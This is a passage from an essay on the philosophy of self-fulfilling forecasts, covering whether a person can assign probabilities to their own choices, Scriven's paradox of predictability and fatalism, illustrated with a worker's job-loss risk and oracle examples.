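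These figures show that people are curious, but looking at a website takes so little effort that visitors need little reason to do it. Sales of genetic tests are stronger evidence, because customers pay for them. Turnwald and colleagues write that millions of people now obtain estimates of their genetic risk. But Vogel and colleagues mention that people also take these tests to trace their ancestors and find unknown relatives, so some customers may not have wanted a health forecast. Counts of customers and visitors also leave out everyone who would rather not know.

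A forecast of a close race may also be more useful to a voter than it seems. Westwood and colleagues start from a standard model in which a person should vote if

P × B + D > C

Here P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the right candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting. In a national election P is tiny, and so is P × B for a selfish voter, whatever the forecast. Gelman objects that many people vote for the good of the whole country. If an electorate is ten times as large, each vote is about a tenth as likely to decide the result, but the result affects ten times as many people. These changes cancel out, so P × B can be substantial even in a very large election.

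A forecast can be valuable to such a voter. Suppose he thinks P × B is worth $50 in a close race and 50 cents in a safe one, voting costs him $20, and he gets no satisfaction from doing his duty. If he thinks both kinds of race are equally likely, he votes, and his expected gain is $5.25. If a forecast tells him which kind it is, he votes only in a close race, and his expected gain rises to $15, so the forecast is worth $9.75 to him. But if many supporters of the same candidate reason this way, a safe race may become close.

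Neither version of the theory, however, explains how players in the voting game responded to forecasts. A player gained $4 by winning instead of losing, and a vote cost $1, so voting for profit made sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round. If 32 other people voted at random, the chance of a tie that one more vote could break would be about 14%. In a group that size or larger, a player who cared only about money should never have voted, and the forecast should have been worth nothing. With only four others voting at random, the chance would be 37.5%, and voting would pay. Westwood and colleagues told some players that their group had between 4 and 21 members and others that it had between about 32 and 512, but the number made no detectable difference within either range. People seem to have voted when they felt that the result was open, and a forecast could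 change that feeling whether or not it was useful to them.

Vogel and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that people mind a warning less when they can do something about it. Participants who were told they had a high risk of diabetes were also told to follow a low-sugar diet, especially as they got older. They were not significantly more concerned than people who had heard no bad news. Participants who were told they coped badly with stress got no such advice and were much more concerned. But the two warnings also differed in timing. Diabetes was decades away for most of the first group, while the second group had to give a speech a few minutes after hearing their result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and tell only half of them what they could do about it.

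## Giving a probability to your own choice while you are making it

The people in these experiments heard a forecast and then decided how to respond. An equilibrium probability has to allow for that decision, so it contains a forecast of what the listener will choose. Suppose a worker knows that he is Threatened, with a 50% risk of losing his job if he carries on as usual and a 20% risk if he makes the extra effort. If q is the probability that he makes the effort, his overall risk is

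0.5 − 0.3q

An overall risk of 20% means he is certain to make the effort, and 32% means he has a 60% chance of making it. He can't believe either number without also believing something about how likely he is to make the effort. Philosophers disagree about whether he can rationally hold such a belief while he is still choosing.

### Not knowing and not having decided

Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from not having decided is called agentive. If the worker is unsure whether his name is on the list, he can find out by looking. If he is unsure whether he'll work late this month, he can settle the question only by deciding. The same fact can be uncertain in different ways for different people. Before he decides, the worker's uncertainty about whether he'll work late is agentive, while his wife's is epistemic.

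He may also be unsure which kind of uncertainty he has. If the effort takes a year, he can decide today to start, but whether he will still be working late in November may depend on willpower he can only estimate.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, held that probabilities can't describe agentive uncertainty. His thesis, known as "deliberation crowds out prediction", is that while you are deciding what to do, you should not assign a probability to what you will do. Other people may assign one, and so may you before you start deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi credits Wolfgang Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to this conclusion. Itzhak Gilboa and Huw Price have also defended versions of it.

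One argument for the thesis is about betting. The odds at which someone will bet on an event are a standard measure of how probable they think it is, but Spohn pointed out that this measure doesn't work for your own acts. Suppose someone offers the Threatened worker a bet that he will carry on as usual. His expected cost is 50 if he carries on and 36 if he makes the effort, so he will take the bet, and carry on to win it, only if winning gains him more than 14. He would refuse to pay 1 for a prize of 10 but would pay 100 for a prize of 120, although the odds are far worse. His answer depends on the size of the gain, so we can't infer from it how likely he thought he was to carry on.

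Levi considers a bet on the option the person already prefers. The worker would pay anything up to the full prize for a bet that he will make the effort, because he can win it by doing what he wants anyway. If his willingness to bet measured his belief, he would have to be certain of making the effort before he had decided to.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that the mistake is to equate beliefs with bets. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), also objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Levi acknowledges that his argument assumes that probabilities equal betting rates. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure what the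 worker expects to do.

Levi also argues that if you gave your choice a probability, it would no longer be open, because you can choose between two acts only if you regard both as serious possibilities. If the worker is certain that he will make the effort, carrying on is no longer a possibility for him, and he has only one option left. Someone who was certain of choosing rationally would likewise have only rational options left, so the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

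Hájek answers that rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if the worker were certain that he would take the better option, he might not yet have worked out which one it was. Being certain that you won't do something also doesn't make you unable to do it. The worker may be certain that he won't insult his manager this afternoon, even though he could.

Joyce goes further and argues that beliefs about your own acts are part of what makes you free. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he holds that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that you can create evidence outweighing any earlier evidence. The worker may have abandoned every previous effort, but by firmly deciding to make this one, he creates new evidence about what he will do.

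### A probability that does no work

Spohn also argues that the probability of an act plays no part in choosing it. The worker compares an expected cost of 36 with one of 50. Each is calculated assuming that he has taken the act in question, so q doesn't appear in either.

Joyce accepts this. In a passage that Amanda Askell quotes in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, he writes that how likely you are to do something is never a good reason for doing it. But he sees no need to ban the probabilities, because they drop out of the calculation. Levi's position is similar. He allows that people can have such probabilities without being incoherent, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

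Hájek thinks such probabilities are useful. He points to Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which a person starts with a probability for each option, raises the probability of any option that looks better than the current average, and repeats this until one option is almost certain. If the worker starts with q at 50%, his average expected cost is 43. The expected cost of making the effort is only 36, so q keeps rising towards 100%. His estimate of his risk falls from 35% to 20% at the same time, so he reaches the equilibrium probability as he reaches his decision.

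A defender of Levi could say that q in this model measures how far the worker has made up his mind, and that a half-formed intention is not a forecast. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute is about words like "intention" and "forecast". They note Joyce also holds that a deliberating person may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which is most of what Levi's supporters wanted.

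The probability can matter for a different decision. Suppose the worker must decide today whether to move to the cheaper flat, but won't decide about the effort until next week. Moving is worthwhile only if his risk is above 27.5%, so he should move if he thinks he is less than 75% likely to make the effort. If he makes both decisions today, he can compare the four combinations and doesn't need q. This is consistent with the crowding-out thesis, which allows probabilities for choices you will make later.

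Hájek's most serious objection is that the thesis would remove other probabilities too. If the worker assigns no probability to making the effort, he can't assign a definite probability to losing his job, and knows only that it is between 20% and 50%. Both probabilities would disappear when he began to deliberate and return when he finished, although under the usual rules beliefs should change only in response to evidence.

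Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that such gaps are ordinary. A satellite navigation system has no route while it recalculates, and a detective weighing new evidence may have no settled view on whether the butler is guilty. They also offer a deeper reason. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, you answer by deciding whether to have it. If she then asks whether you expect to order toast this morning, she seems to be asking the same question again.

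That describes well how people usually answer questions about what they are about to do, but it doesn't show that the worker must lose a forecast he already has. If a trusted oracle told him last week that he would make the effort, he can remember and believe this while he considers whether the effort is worth 16.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Grant Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, examines cases in which a belief changes the event it is about without any choice in between. In one case, a woman who can read your mind will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. In another, she will snap them if and only if you don't believe she will.

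To treat these cases with probabilities, Reaber supposes that the mind reader finds out your probability c for the event and then gives it a chance of f(c). If you know f and you know your own c, you also know the chance. It would be irrational to know an event's chance and yet give it some other probability, so you need

f(c) = c

This is the condition for an equilibrium probability, with your own belief in place of the oracle's announcement.

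If she will snap her fingers if and only if you believe she will, you would be right whether you were certain that she will or certain that she won't. So there are at least two equilibria, and your evidence doesn't favour either. Reaber suspects that rationality may not either, and that you might reasonably just move to one. The philosopher David Velleman holds a similar view, which many of his colleagues reject because they think beliefs should follow evidence.

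Reaber also imagines that the king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Each morning you study a prisoner's file, and the king then has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to your probability of the execution, so every number is an equilibrium. Reaber suggests that after enough mornings you might come to think of yourself as deciding the prisoner's fate.

The Threatened worker is in a similar position. He gives up if he expects a 50% risk and makes the effort if he expects a 20% risk, and either expectation would come true. In his case, expecting to make the effort is hard to tell apart from deciding to make it.

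If someone snaps her fingers only when you don't believe she will, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose she has a 90% chance of snapping if your probability that she will is one half or less, and a 10% chance if it is higher. Whatever probability you choose, you know that the true chance is different. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma and finds that all the arguments that such dilemmas are impossible fail. Choosing the least inaccurate probability doesn't solve the problem, because you would still know it was wrong.

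But the dilemma requires you to know your own probability exactly, and real people don't. If you thought your probability was as likely to be above one half as not, you would expect the chance of a snap to be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, so a probability of 50% would be consistent. Reaber doubts that people could arrange to be uncertain in exactly this way.

Reaber also describes a guessing game that needs no mind reading. Someone will later ask you whether, at a certain earlier moment, you thought an event more likely than not. If you say no, she makes the event 90% likely, and if you say yes or avoid the question, she makes it 10% likely. If you intend to answer honestly, you can't keep a firm belief either way once you foresee your answer. You have to stay near 50%, then move to 10% or 90% when you learn what you said. Reaber worries that this may be a real dilemma for people like us.

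The worker with the sharp threshold also had no equilibrium probability, but he can avoid the problem. It arose because he treated the oracle's number, which had to allow for his choice, as his risk if he carried on. If he knows that his risk is 50% if he carries on and 20% if he makes the effort, he can compare the 50% with his 36% threshold, decide to make the effort, and only then conclude that his risk is 20%. This works because his belief affects his job only through what he does. The mind reader responds to the belief itself, so her victim can't settle the probability by making a decision first.

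Askell proposes a thesis weaker than Levi's, "deliberation limits prediction". It holds that nobody can always predict what a free person will do, even with full information about that person and even if the person never chooses at random. Her example is a man who does the opposite of whatever he hears predicted. Under this thesis, people can give accurate probabilities to many of their own choices, but the limit also applies to predictions that others make about them. The example also casts doubt on Joyce's rule, because if the man enjoys defying predictions, he has a good reason to consider what he is likely to do. Askell concludes that the limit may not matter much, since it appears where a prediction affects what it predicts.

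### Certain, but still up to you

Many philosophers explain the tension between predicting and deciding by saying that we do them from different standpoints. When you predict what you will do, you see yourself as an object whose behaviour has causes, whereas when you decide, you see yourself as someone with a choice to make. The idea goes back to Kant, and in some versions you cannot take both standpoints at once.

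In her draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026), Pamela Hieronymi argues that there are simply two questions, whether you will do something and whether to do it, so we don't need standpoints. Evidence bears on the first question, and the advantages and disadvantages of doing it bear on the second. Answering the first doesn't answer the second. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You may be certain that you will go, but you won't walk intentionally until you decide to.

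You may not have to forget the prediction in order to decide. Hieronymi concentrates on what she calls happy cases, in which you predict that you will do what you think you should. For example, someone can be sure that she will accept a job and then accept it. She might be sure only because she has already decided, so Hieronymi also considers a man whose best friend confidently tells him that he will adopt a child. The man trusts his friend and believes the prediction, but he doesn't yet see the reasons in the way that his friend expects. As he comes to see them that way, his confidence in the prediction should grow.

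An oracle is like this friend but is never wrong. If Hieronymi is right, the worker can believe the oracle's forecast, and so know what he will choose, and still have the choice to make.

Hieronymi also distinguishes being certain about the future from being unable to affect it. A patient may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but deciding whether to prevent it would be pointless, so she can only plan around it. In the happy cases, the outcome is certain but depends on a decision, so it would be a mistake to plan around it as though the decision no longer mattered.

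Stephen White gives an example of that mistake in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020). A friend comes into some money and tells you that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but insists that he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. He may well be right about the evidence, but he offers it as an answer to the question of what to do with the money.

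### The worker who hears "20%"

The oracle's "20%" is correct for the Threatened worker only if he is certain to make the effort. If there were a 10% chance that he wouldn't, his risk would be 23%. So to believe her, he has to believe that he will make the effort.

His risk is 20% only if he makes the effort, so he would be wrong to use that figure as a reason to skip it. He might be tempted to reason that his expected loss is already 20 and that the effort would only add 16. But without the effort his risk is 50%, which makes his expected loss 50. Making the effort brings the total to 36, so skipping it would leave him 14 worse off.

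The same reasoning would be correct if the company were dismissing a fifth of its workers by lottery. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, makes this point with two runners who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. The first has to win a place in a lottery. The second has to keep up her training, and she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova argues that the second runner would be wrong to think about her chance as the first does, because whether she trains is up to her.

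The oracle also could not truthfully tell a worker that his risk is 20% if he would respond by skipping the effort, because his risk would then be 50%. She can truthfully say "20%" only to someone who will still make the effort after hearing it.

But the forecast gives him little reason to make the effort. If he would do whatever she predicted, she would have been right whichever act she predicted, so he can't infer from her forecast which act is better. If he would have reached the same decision without hearing the forecast, it is some evidence of where his own reasoning will lead, but his reason for making the effort still has to come from the 50% and the 20%.

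A harder case is a worker who doubts that he will finish what he starts. Suppose his expected cost is 36 if he finishes. If he gives up halfway, it is 58, because he has spent 8 units of effort and his risk is still 50%. He does better to start only if his chance of finishing is above about 36%. If he judges from his record that the chance is 30%, starting has an expected cost of 51.4, and he would do slightly better not to start. If he instead treats finishing as his decision, he should start.

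White thinks we shouldn't use our expected failures as an excuse to enjoy what we would otherwise have to go without. According to Hieronymi, one of White's examples is a man on a strict diet who expects to abandon it soon and so has the extra-cheese pizza for lunch. The worker who stays at home in the evenings because he would probably have given up by spring reasons the same way. Yet if he is going to give up, he will only lose 8 units by starting and save nothing.

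Vavova advises treating a poor record as evidence that the task is difficult, and looking for help with it. Hieronymi similarly recommends finding a strategy that changes the prediction, such as a side bet that raises the stakes. If the worker could make sure he finished by promising a colleague to stay late with her, and the arrangement added 5 units, his expected cost would be 41, compared with 50 if he never starts.

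## Whether a correct forecast of your own future takes away freedom

The LessWrong poster who wanted the equilibrium probability also wrote that learning it "feels like I'm losing freedom", and asked how far the experience of freedom depends on being uncertain. A commenter found this unsurprising, because the oracle can't name an equilibrium probability without telling you something about your own future acts. You will therefore either feel some loss of freedom or disbelieve her, the commenter argued.

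A worker who hears "20%" from the oracle might feel less free for three different reasons. He might believe that his act is already fixed, that the number leaves him nothing to decide, or that he can't prove the oracle wrong.

If his act is fixed, the oracle didn't fix it by knowing about it. Suppose she works out that he will make the effort, writes this down and never shows anyone. His life goes exactly as it would have if she had never thought about him. He may still wonder whether he is free if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, but so may people whose futures nobody has forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns that philosophers have tended to confuse determinism with predictability and with fate. The other two complaints are about hearing the forecast.

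### Doing the opposite of whatever the oracle announces

Suppose the worker resolves to prove the oracle wrong. If she announces that he will make the effort, he will carry on as usual, and if she announces that he will carry on, he will make the effort. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that nobody can rationally predict such a person, even in secret, under three conditions:

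- He chooses rationally between at least two acts, and is able to do any of them.
- He gains more by making the forecast wrong than he could lose by taking the worse act. For a Threatened worker, who is 14 units worse off on average if he carries on, proving the forecaster wrong must be worth more than 14.
- He knows what information the forecaster has about him, and can work out what it implies before he has to choose.

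Suppose the forecaster's information correctly implied that he would make the effort, so she predicted that he would. Even if she kept her prediction to herself, he could work it out from the same information, and he would carry on as usual to make it false. That contradicts the supposition. The same argument rules out a correct prediction that he will carry on. Scriven concluded that her information implies either a false prediction or none.

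Scriven proposed an experiment to answer the possible objection that if we knew everything about the man, he would have to do what we predicted. Someone guesses aloud whether the man will turn his head left or right, and the man turns it the other way. Scriven reasoned that each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses had matched would be about one in a thousand, so the man would almost certainly have defied the predictor at least once.

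This reasoning is wrong, because every guess in the experiment turns out false. An all-knowing observer who kept quiet would have known what the guesser would say and predicted the opposite. The experiment shows that the man can reliably do the opposite of what he hears, but not that he can make a true forecast false.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 that the forecaster and the worker might not both have time to finish their calculations. She has to work through his reasoning, which includes his reasoning about her, and he has the same problem in reverse. This is a serious objection if he has to duplicate her calculation. But Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, avoid it by having her reveal her prediction at a set time before he acts. He then only needs to reverse what he hears. If P is her prediction and A is his act,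 she needs P = A, but he makes sure that A = not-P. Together these give

P = not-P

No amount of information or computing power will solve this equation.

Even so, a forecaster can be right if she keeps her forecast secret. Suppose the oracle has to make an announcement and chooses "You will carry on as usual". She knows the worker will do the opposite, so she writes "He will make the effort" on a slip of paper and locks it in a drawer. The forecast on the slip is correct even though her announcement is false, provided the worker can't see the slip or work out what is on it. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the same point about a predictor that has stored the right answer in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven confused what the information implies with what somebody in the same world can deduce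 and use as a prediction.

Defeating a forecast also doesn't prove that you are free. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. You enter a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Anyone could build such a box, but nobody would call it free. You can also be free without defying forecasts. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. You have no good reason not to, so you help, and the correct prediction doesn't make you any less free.

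Probabilistic forecasts are harder to defy. Scriven suggests that if someone predicts you will choose certain options r% of the time, you can choose them (100 − r)% of the time instead. This fails when r is 50. If the Threatened worker follows this rule, the oracle can correctly announce a 50% chance that he will make the effort. To leave her without a true answer, he needs a sharp threshold. For example, he could always carry on if she announces more than 50%, and always make the effort if she doesn't.

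### Oracles and books inside the world

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. He claimed that it could predict everything in a deterministic universe. But if such an intelligence lived in the same universe as Ismael's box and had to enter its prediction into the box, either the prediction would be wrong or the box would malfunction.

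Ismael concludes that no such intelligence could exist inside the universe. To deduce the future from a list of past events, you need to know that the list is complete, because one more object could change what happens next. Someone inside the universe could collect facts forever without learning that there were no more. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst prefers an earlier proposal of Ismael's. On that view, the laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including whatever the box is going to do, so nobody can know all the laws before the box acts.

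These may be good reasons to think that nobody could predict everything, but they don't explain the worker's case. A technician who knows only how the box is wired can say what it will do after each input, but still can't enter a correct prediction. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox shows only that you can't predict something while acting to disprove your prediction. This modest conclusion is enough to explain the worker's case.

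Alvin Goldman (1968) considered a much longer forecast, a "book of life" containing a complete and correct account of one person's life. He suggested that in some deterministic universes, that person could read the book without making any of it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible but call such a book a "quirky exception", because everything in it must still be true after the reader has read it. They think forecasts that affect their own truth generally have no solution.

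That seems too pessimistic about a single sentence. Suppose the sentence predicts which of two things the reader will do. He might do whatever it says, do the opposite, do the first thing regardless or do the second thing regardless. The author can write a true prediction in every case except the one where the reader does the opposite. But a book comes true only if the reader defies none of its sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1% chance of provoking him to defy it, a book of 1,000 sentences would have about one chance in 23,000 of coming true. The worker's "20%" is a single sentence, so it has a much better chance than the book.

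### "It will be 20% whatever I do"

Even if the worker doesn't want to defy the oracle, he may feel that she has left him nothing to decide. He might reason that because his risk will be 20%, it will be 20% whatever he does, so making an effort is pointless. Philosophers call this the idle argument, because anyone who believed it would never bother to do anything.

The argument confuses two claims. Let R(a) be his risk if he takes act a, and let a* be the act he will in fact take. The oracle's forecast means that

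R(a*) = 20%

The idle argument needs a much stronger claim:

R(a) = 20% for every act a

Only the first claim is true of the Threatened worker, because a* is the effort and his risk without it is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines fatalism as the thesis that events are destined to happen "no matter what we do", and a correct forecast doesn't imply that.

The fatalist would be right only in a very strange world. Ismael mentions the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather but always fails, because his gun jams or he slips on a banana peel. An oracle who always announced a forecast and was always right would need similar accidents to keep her forecasts true. Whenever a contrary worker tried to stay late to prove her wrong, his office would catch fire or he would fall ill. He could fairly say that he had lost his freedom. But an oracle who can stay silent when no answer would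 be true doesn't need such accidents.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow explains why the idle argument is tempting. As long as the worker trusts the oracle, he will believe that his risk is 20%, whichever act he is leaning towards. Because he can't change this belief by choosing differently, it seems to him that he can't change the risk either. Gallow calls this the "fatalistic illusion". To counter it, he suggests imagining that a friend is making the choice while you watch, and that you know more than your friend does.

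In a well-known example, a man must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city it predicted he would choose. Death's predictions are extremely reliable, so the man expects to die either way and may feel that it doesn't matter where he goes. But if he sets off for Aleppo, a friend who knows that Death is there can see that going to Damascus would save his life.

Gallow applies the same test to a case from the philosopher Reuben Stern. Smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that yours will blacken. Stern thinks you should go ahead and smoke, since your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow adds the assumption that you are confident only smoking would blacken them. You then know that they will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever you do. If you smoke and die of cancer, a friend could truthfully say that you would have lived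 if you hadn't smoked.

Gallow also separates what is known from what is inevitable. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100. If you did, you would not have known you were going to take the $1, because the oracle would have been wrong or would have said something else.

This also applies to the worker for whom either "50%" or "20%" would come true. If he hears "50%" and gives up, the oracle's forecast is correct, but he has still chosen badly. The forecast gave him no reason to give up, even though it was evidence that he would.

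### What the oracle's promise covers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a bet that seems to show the opposite. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 if they win and loses 2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox gains 2 if they win and loses 1 if they lose. Before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win your bet. Betting on the Red Sox gains more if she says you will win and loses less if she says you won't, so it seems you should always bet on them. But doing so loses 0.7 per game on average, while always betting on the Yankees gains 0.7.

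Chris Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that the oracle's statement only has to be true of the bet you actually make, and that it is a mistake to assume it covers both bets. If the Yankees are going to win, she can say "You will win" only to someone who will then bet on the Yankees. If you always bet on the Red Sox, you will hear "You will lose" nine times in ten.

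Sometimes the forecaster can't truthfully say whether you will win or lose. Suppose you would bet on the Red Sox after hearing that you will win, and on the Yankees after hearing that you will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either statement would be false. But you can still infer the winner from her silence if she says "You will win" whenever it would be true. She will then say it only when the Red Sox are going to win, so you can bet on the Yankees whenever she is silent. You will win every bet, gaining 1.1 per game on average, as much as if she told you the winner.

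A commenter on Leong's post described another way to profit from being contrary. If the oracle charged a large fee for every prediction, you could avoid the fee by making sure that no prediction would be true.

The same commenter raised a difficulty for Leong. A person who is still deciding doesn't know which act he will take, so he doesn't know which act the promise covers. The commenter suggested he should treat the promise as true for each act he considers. That brings back the idle argument for the Threatened worker. If he hears "You will keep your job" and assumes this is true whichever act he takes, the effort looks like a waste of 16 units.

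Gallow's answer comes from causal decision theory, which tells you to choose the act that would bring about the best results. One of his examples is a pauper about to go into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his life savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't, and an oracle has told him that he will survive. The Threatened worker who hears that he will keep his job is in a similar position:

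| | Cost of making the effort | Cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| If he will in fact make the effort | 16 | 50 |
| If he will in fact carry on | 36 | 0 |

The promise applies only to the act he will take, so he won't lose his job by taking it, but the ordinary risks apply to the other act. He can correctly think that the effort was worth making if he makes it, and that it was unnecessary if he carries on. Let q be the probability he gives to making the effort. The expected cost of making it is then 36 − 20q, compared with 50q for carrying on, so he should make the effort if q is above about 51%.

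Oddly, what the agent should do depends on what he expects to do. Gallow considers this a problem for causal decision theory, but he thinks the theory is right about what each act would achieve.

The worker can avoid the problem by choosing a plan before he asks. Suppose effort never backfires, and whenever the promise would come true, the oracle promises that he will keep his job. If he plans to carry on whatever she says, he will hear the promise half the time, and his expected cost is 50. If he plans to make the effort after hearing it and to carry on otherwise, he will hear it 80% of the time, and his expected cost is 32.8. A worker who would relax after hearing the promise is less likely to hear it.

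### What the worker might really lose

The oracle can say "20%" only to a worker whose response to hearing it is already settled, even if he doesn't know this himself. The strongest argument that she takes something away from him starts from this fact. Scriven similarly concluded that God could know what we will do only by hiding that knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to be contrary.

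But the oracle doesn't need to take anything away from the worker. She can stay silent with people who would defy her and speak to those who wouldn't. Even the worker who hears "20%" may still be ready to defy her if he has a good reason. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts of their own behaviour. They might reject a forecast if they found that someone was using it to manipulate them, or that it relied on social pressures they no longer wanted to give in to. For example, the worker might refuse to work late if he learned that his manager had commissioned the forecast to get unpaid overtime. The oracle would have to account for this before she spoke.

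Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that this kind of control is an essential part of freedom. An engineer could give Ismael's box an extra switch so that it defied predictions only under certain conditions, but it still wouldn't be free, because it would have no reason of its own for accepting one prediction and rejecting another.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay had a stricter test for forecasts of human choices. As Rummens and Cuypers describe it, a forecast is true only if it would be equally true whether or not the person heard and believed it. They object that, by this standard, no statement about what someone will do could be true or false. The test does distinguish between two workers, however. One already knows that he is Threatened and will make the effort anyway, so his risk is 20% whether or not the oracle speaks. The other doesn't know, and would have carried on with a risk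 of 50% if the oracle had said nothing. Her forecast changed what he did only by letting him respond to his real situation, which is hard to see as a loss of freedom.

He has a better complaint if more than one answer would have come true, because the oracle then decides what he does by choosing which answer to give. He loses some control over his life to her, as he would to a friend whose opinion had the same effect on him, whether or not the friend could see the future.

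The poster's question about experience is harder to answer. Not knowing how you will choose may be part of the experience of choosing. If people cannot predict a choice while deliberating about it, a worker who believed the forecast could no longer deliberate. Even if he can deliberate, he already knows what he will choose, and he may feel that he is acting out a decision instead of making one. This could matter to him even if he makes the same choice, for the same reasons, as he would have without the forecast.

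That feeling, like the worry that kept the worker awake, would make the oracle's answer worth less to him. If he minded the feeling enough, he would be better off not asking her for that number.
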